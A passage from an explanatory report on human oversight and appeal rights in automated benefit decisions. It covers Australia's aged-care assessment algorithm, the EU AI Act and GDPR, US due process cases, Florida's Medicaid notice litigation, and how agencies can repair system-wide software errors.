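- Assessors and delegates have no legal authority to replace a result, even when they think it is clinically inappropriate.
- The department had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results.
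- It had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to explain automated decisions plainly, publish the rules and algorithms behind them and tell people how to seek a review. The other was to give some body the job of monitoring and auditing them.

The Ombudsman warned that the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless the department was more open about it. The official who wrote the October 2025 email had argued that it was not a black box, so independent experts could examine it. Both views can be right, because the equations may be simple enough for an expert to follow, but outsiders cannot check them if the department keeps them secret. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was unclear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's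 results.

The Ombudsman's main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower plan for complex cases. The Ombudsman did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The recommendation is therefore based on the lack of a way to fix a bad result, which is a problem even if bad results are rare.

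According to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, a Senate committee went further in an interim report in November and called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The committee found that flawed scoring was delaying care and forcing people into hospitals and care homes too early. Such harm is plausible, since people who get too little help at home may fall or stop managing their medicines. But it is hard to say how many admissions the algorithm caused, because frail people often go into hospital whatever help they get.

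The government expects to open its own route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) describes Rae's original plan, which would let a delegate refer a case to the head of the department, who could then decide it at their discretion. Rae expects this to affect only a few people, whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture". The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer rights of appeal.

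How well this route works will depend largely on how easily delegates can refer a case. If they referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would decide 2,000 cases, or about eight every working day. If it has too few staff for that, it may discourage referrals or leave frail people waiting. The route also won't help people like the man with poor sight unless the assessor or delegate notices that the result does not fit.

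In June 2026 the government announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress within months, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. An independent review of both the funding levels and the priority system is due to report in the first half of 2027.

### Whether staff should be free to override

The usual arguments against letting staff override results freely are that it leads to inconsistency, favouritism and higher costs. An assessor may be more generous to someone who is articulate, has a persistent relative or comes from a similar background. Overrides would then favour the people who are already best at getting help. Staff can also be wrong. In the chatbot experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, even those whose chatbot was always correct rejected about a third of its answers on hard questions.

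A hypothetical example shows how an override could make results worse. Suppose an algorithm gives the wrong level to 80 of 1,000 people. Assessors correct half of those errors, but they also wrongly change 5% of the 920 correct results:

- Errors without an override: 80
- Errors that assessors correct: 40
- New errors that they introduce: 920 × 5% = 46
- Errors with an override: 80 − 40 + 46 = 86

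If staff wrongly changed only 2% of the correct results, they would introduce about 18 errors, and the total number of errors would fall to 58. The number of wrong changes therefore matters as much as the number of errors staff catch.

Rae has said that Ruston's bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. Raising someone from level two to level four costs about A$14,000 a year, so A$6 billion would pay for about 430,000 one-year increases, or about 107,000 people at any time if the estimate covers four years, as Australian budgets often do. The government may be assuming that assessors would be as generous as they were under the old system, but a limited override would not necessarily lead to that.

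Agencies can design an override to reduce these risks:

- Staff record the reason and the evidence, such as a specialist's report on the person's sight.
- They can change the result by one level themselves, but need a second clinician's approval for more.
- Auditors re-assess a random sample of overridden and accepted results without knowing which is which.
- The agency compares override rates between offices and investigates unusually high or low ones.

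Such audits would take little staff time. If assessors overrode 5% of 200,000 results a year, they would make 10,000 overrides. Checking one in 20 of these, along with 500 accepted results, would require 1,000 new assessments. At three hours each, they would take 3,000 hours a year, which is less than two full-time jobs.

Records of overrides can also reveal faults in the algorithm. If many assessors raise the level of people with very poor sight, the algorithm is probably giving too little weight to sight. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result. Even with such records, the department would still have to correct the algorithm. As Yesil points out, letting clinicians override a result does not repair the software that produced the error.

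### What the law requires

European and American rules differ in whether they require human oversight of benefit decisions, and some are not yet in force:

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk AI so that people can override its results and stop it | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for benefit systems |
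| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Postponed to the same date |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations may not make decisions with serious effects solely by automated means, with some exceptions | In force since May 2018 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies must provide human oversight of high-impact AI | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |
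| US federal guidance for states, 2024 | The health and agriculture departments recommend human oversight of AI in benefit programmes | Advice only |

The AI Act comes closest to covering all four powers. It classifies as high-risk the AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, end or reclaim essential benefits. Under Article 14, the person overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse a result and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 also requires agencies to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk to people's health, safety or rights. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

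However, the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program like Robodebt's, which divided annual wages by 26, would probably fall outside it, although Robodebt caused more harm than many systems that use machine learning. The Australian tool would be harder to classify, because people wrote some of its rules but its equations draw on data from past assessments.

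Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies even to simple rules. It covers decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. European data-protection authorities have said that this is not enough unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, an official who had to approve whatever level the software produced would not count as meaningful human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court also ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A country can still authorise fully automated benefit decisions by law if it protects people's rights in other ways.

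In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires a federal agency to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum standards, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The memorandum does not bind states, but federal law already reserves their SNAP eligibility decisions for civil servants. Giving staff the legal authority to decide does not guarantee that they can reject the software's result. Australia's assessment delegates are also the legal decision-makers, but they have to approve the level that the algorithm gives them.

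## Notices, appeals and repair

When staff miss an error, the person it harms has to find out about the decision, realise that it is wrong and object in time. In the United States, the right to object before a benefit stops comes largely from one Supreme Court case.

### Goldberg v. Kelly and its limits

In 1968, John Kelly and other New York City residents sued over how the city ended welfare payments. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

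The city then began giving people seven days' notice and let them ask a senior official, in writing, to review the decision. They could not speak to that official or question witnesses. They could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that New York City had to give welfare recipients reasons and a hearing before it stopped their payments. People who met the conditions for welfare had a legal right to it, so the city owed them due process, meaning a fair procedure before the government takes something away. At the hearing, recipients could speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to decide based on the evidence. The majority reasoned that someone wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while she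 appeals. Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people who did not qualify and could never repay the money. He thought it might respond by investigating applicants for longer before helping them.

The Court later limited the rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), allowing the government to stop disability insurance payments without a prior hearing, partly because those payments are not based on financial need. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. The Court also said that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. This test works poorly for software errors because a system can be right in most cases but wrong every time for a small group, as Tennessee's was for some disabled adults.

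In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a general notice was enough when Congress reduced food aid for a whole class of households. The Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving a benefit, though many lower courts think they do. Gilman points out another gap in protection, since due process binds governments but private companies now run much of the fraud detection.

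The central question in the Florida Medicaid case was how much a notice must explain. State of Florida's *States Initial Brief* (2026) argued that the trial judge had misapplied *Goldberg*. It favoured the test from *Mullane*, a 1950 case, under which a notice must be reasonably likely to inform people of a decision and give them a chance to object. The enrollees' lawyers had already argued in National Health Law Program's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’ Response in Opposition* (2026) that a notice exists so that people can find and correct errors. The appeals court upheld the ruling in the enrollees' favour.

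### How a notice can expose an error

Suppose a state plans to end Medicaid for a six-year-old, Leo. He lives with his parents, Ana and David, and a baby born in January. The software has missed the baby. Here are two notices of the same decision, both dated 14 March:

| | Vague notice | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Medicaid will end on 31 March for one or more household members. | Leo's Medicaid will end on 31 March. Nobody else's cover changes. |
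| Reason | Income is too high for this programme. | Income is $3,900 a month. The limit for a child in a household of three is $3,600. |
| Data used | None given | Household: Ana, David and Leo. Income: David's wages for February, from his employer. |
| Deadline | You may request a hearing. | Ask for a hearing by 31 March and Leo keeps his cover until the decision. You can still ask until 12 June, but his cover will stop in the meantime. |

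Ana cannot check the vague notice. She knows that David earns $3,900, so she may assume the state is right. With the usable notice, she can see that the baby is missing from the household count. If the limit for a household of four is $4,350, Leo qualifies, and a phone call might settle the matter without a hearing.

The Florida judge required most of these details. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) requires the state to give the household size and income it used, name the category in which the person had been covered, and explain any change of category. Florida argued that people already knew their category, but a new mother who loses her coverage too early "based on income" can't tell from those words that the state has stopped treating her as a new mother, whose income should not matter.

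The judge made one concession and let the state link to a table of income limits instead of stating the limit it applied, because Florida's old software does not save that limit. The table must include the deductions, so that people can compare their income with a single number.

Florida's old notices combined every decision made on one day about a family's Medicaid, food aid and cash aid, apparently because the state thought one letter would be less confusing than several. Sections about different categories of Medicaid all had the heading "Medicaid", and Venkatasubban reports that even state employees sometimes couldn't tell whose coverage was ending.

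The state also argued that people could look elsewhere for what the notices left out. The evidence at trial was against it:

- In April 2024, callers asked to speak to an agent 1.38 million times. The phone system cut off 54% of these calls before they reached a queue, and only 32% reached an agent. Some people called repeatedly, so the share of people who eventually got through was probably higher.
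- An agent wrongly told Lily Mezquita, one of the mothers who testified, that her protection after pregnancy had ended with the pandemic rules. The agent was consulting more experienced colleagues during the call.
- Until April 2024, a fact sheet on the state's website gave the length of cover after pregnancy as two months instead of 12. A mother who checked it would have concluded that the software's mistake was correct.

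### Keeping the benefit during an appeal

Omega Young, the Indiana woman who lost Medicaid after missing a renewal interview while in hospital with cancer, won her appeal the day after she died, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article. An appeal can prevent this kind of harm only if the benefit continues until the decision. In American programmes, that depends on the kind of decision and on how quickly the person acts:

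| Decision | Does help continue during an appeal? |
|---|---|
| The state ends someone's Medicaid | Yes, if she asks for a hearing before the end date, unless the only dispute is about the law or policy itself |
| The state cuts SNAP during the period it has already approved | Yes, if the household appeals within the notice period |
| The state refuses to renew SNAP | No, because the approved period has ended |
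| The state refuses a new application | No |
| A WISeR contractor refuses a treatment | No, because the treatment has not started |

Continued benefits do not help many of the families who lose food aid, because so many of those losses happen at renewal. Others miss out because of the time limit. States usually have to give at least ten days' notice, but a letter may take several of those days to arrive. Avery and colleagues report that Chianne D., the mother of a toddler with cystic fibrosis, had only a few days' warning that her family's Medicaid would end.

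States can also interpret the exception for disputes about law or policy too broadly. Florida argued that it did not have to restore cover during late appeals because the terminations resulted from applying the law. The judge rejected this because almost any decision applies some law. She read the exception as applying to general changes, such as a lower income limit for everyone. People who dispute the facts, such as the income the state counted, keep their cover.

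A person who loses her appeal may have to repay what she received in the meantime. For example, a state cuts a household's food aid by $200 a month, and the appeal takes two months. If the household keeps the full amount and loses, it owes $400. Suppose 100 households appeal and 60 win:

- Without continued benefits, 60 households go short by $400 each, or $24,000 in total, until they win.
- With continued benefits, the state overpays 40 households by $400 each, or $16,000, and can try to recover it.

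The risk of keeping benefits during an appeal is harder to judge in Medicaid, where a state may seek to recover the cost of care. A parent who fears a hospital bill may decline continued coverage even though the state's decision is probably wrong. To reduce this fear, a state could include a realistic estimate of what the person might owe in the notice, or promise not to recover money from people who appealed in good faith.

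### How many people appeal and win

The best national figures concern refused treatments, not lost eligibility. KFF has published them for private Medicare Advantage plans, and the health department's inspector general for the private plans that run much of Medicaid:

| Programme | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
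| Medicaid managed care, 2019 | 11% | 36% | 4% |

Medicare Advantage plans' refusals were overturned in 82% of appeals, but the appeals alone cannot show what share of all refusals were wrong, because nobody appealed the other 88.3%. That share could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and their doctors may help them. Suppose a health plan refuses 1,000 requests, 130 of them wrongly. Patients appeal 100 of the 1,000 refusals, including 80 of the wrong ones. Then 80% of appeals succeed, but 13% of all refusals are wrong, and 50 wrongly refused patients never appeal.

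The inspector general found similar numbers by checking a random sample of the prior authorization requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused in one week of June 2019. Of those requests, 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. Some successful appeals include documents that were missing from the original request, so the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

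Errors can also be very common in decisions that people don't appeal. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

Appeal figures also leave out mistakes that agencies correct informally. Lawyers at the Florida Health Justice Project can often restore a client's Medicaid by contacting the state agency's top lawyer, according to KFF Health News. Few Floridians know of this route. An agency that counts only hearings will miss these errors, even though a lawyer's call may be its first sign of a system-wide fault.

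### The household-renewal fault of 2023

Appeals correct one case at a time, but a fault that CMS (the agency that oversees Medicare and Medicaid) dealt with in 2023 had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

Federal rules require states to try to renew each person's Medicaid from existing records before asking for a form. Software in many states tested whole households instead. If the records could not confirm that every member still qualified, the state sent the family a form. If nobody returned it, everyone lost coverage, including people whose eligibility the records had already confirmed.

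Children were especially at risk because their income limits are usually higher. Suppose a mother earns $2,800 a month, and the limit is $2,400 for her and $4,500 for her son. The state should renew the son's cover automatically and request information only about the mother's eligibility. If it instead sends one form for both of them to an old address and gets no reply, the son loses his cover even though the family's income is $1,700 below his limit.

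On 30 August 2023, CMS told every state to check for the fault. Three weeks later, it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had found it, and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. States had to restore coverage from the date it had ended, without requiring new applications, and stop removing people in this way until they had fixed the fault.

This repair was as broad as the fault. The states already held records confirming that these people qualified, so staff could search the closed cases for them. Restoring cover to the original date also let Medicaid pay bills from the gap. It could not make up for a check-up that a parent had cancelled, and some families may not have known that their children were insured again.

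### When records do not show who was eligible

Florida's notices were harder to repair because they had gone to everyone the state removed over income, whether the decision was right or wrong. The judge refused to reinstate the whole group automatically, because many people might no longer qualify and some had found other insurance. She ordered new notices, with a chance to appeal and to get coverage back during the appeal.

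A hypothetical calculation shows what is at stake. WLRN put the number of people due a new notice at roughly 500,000. Suppose 100,000 of them still qualify:

- If 15% of those who qualify respond to the notice, 15,000 regain cover and 85,000 do not.
- If the state reinstates everyone for two months while it checks them, all 100,000 regain cover. At $300 a month, covering the other 400,000 costs $240 million.

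In 2023, Oregon restored medical benefits to people in one programme whom it had found to be over the income or asset limits, because it was worried that people had not understood its notices. It also paused further closures until it had improved the notices.

In its *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026), Florida objected that it had used its notices for 35 years and that the order kept it from enforcing its income limits. The order would indeed keep people on Medicaid who no longer qualified, but the appeals court refused to suspend it. Florida had to send the new notices by 1 May 2026 or reinstate the people who had not received one, according to the National Health Law Program's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*. Under such a deadline, the state bears the consequences of delay instead of the families.

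### Back-payment and damages

Getting money for past losses is harder. Under *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay benefits it wrongly withheld. They can order the state to tell people how to file claims under its own procedures, as the Florida judge did for unpaid medical bills. People who never see the letter, or no longer have their bills, may get nothing.

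States generally restore no more than 12 months of lost SNAP benefits, so when an error lasts longer than that, the household's loss keeps growing but the amount the agency owes does not. If an error costs a household $100 a month for three years before anyone finds it, the household loses $3,600 and gets back $1,200.

People usually have to file a separate lawsuit to get damages for evictions, bankruptcies or worse health. The Robodebt and MiDAS settlements came years after the accusations, partly because courts first had to decide whether people could sue. Gilman argues that hearings are vital but not enough against harm on this scale. Carney similarly concludes that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected system-wide harm.

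A modest reform would require an agency that loses or concedes an appeal to record the cause and search for other cases with the same feature. The agency could then no longer settle one person's case to avoid a ruling and leave the same error in other people's cases.

### Trade secrets

Even a person who appeals in time may be unable to find out how the software reached its result. Suppliers often treat their formulas and code as trade secrets, because they paid to develop them and a competitor could sell a cheaper copy. Agencies may have agreed by contract to keep them confidential, and they also fear that people who know what triggers a fraud check will learn to avoid it.

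Idaho cut the care budgets of some adults with developmental disabilities using a formula that it tried to withhold as a trade secret. In the federal lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a court ordered the state to disclose the formula. The plaintiffs' experts then found that officials had discarded about two-thirds of their records as incomplete or faulty and built the formula from the rest. A person at an ordinary hearing could not have discovered this flaw from her own file. In 2016 the judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated due process.

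Fear of cheating is a poor reason to hide how a state calculates eligibility or hours of care, although it is reasonable for some fraud scores. If criminals learn that the software flags ten claims from one internet address, they will send nine. But a mother who learns that pension contributions do not count as income, and then reports hers, gives the state a more accurate figure.

The commercial argument for secrecy is also weaker for benefits than for most products. The law sets the eligibility rules, so a supplier has no good claim to own them. It may have a claim to the code, but a person challenging a decision usually needs only the facts, the rule and the calculation in her case. If the formula itself may be wrong, as in Idaho, a court can let independent experts examine it under an order not to share it. Carney goes further and argues for publishing government algorithms without exceptions.

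Disclosure alone would not have helped most people in Florida. The state's income table was public, but its format made it almost useless. Jarvis Ramil, a community health educator with a master's degree, needed a few months and help from experienced colleagues and lawyers to learn to use it with the policy manual. Ending trade secrecy would help experts find faults like Idaho's, but most families would gain more from a notice they can check on their own.
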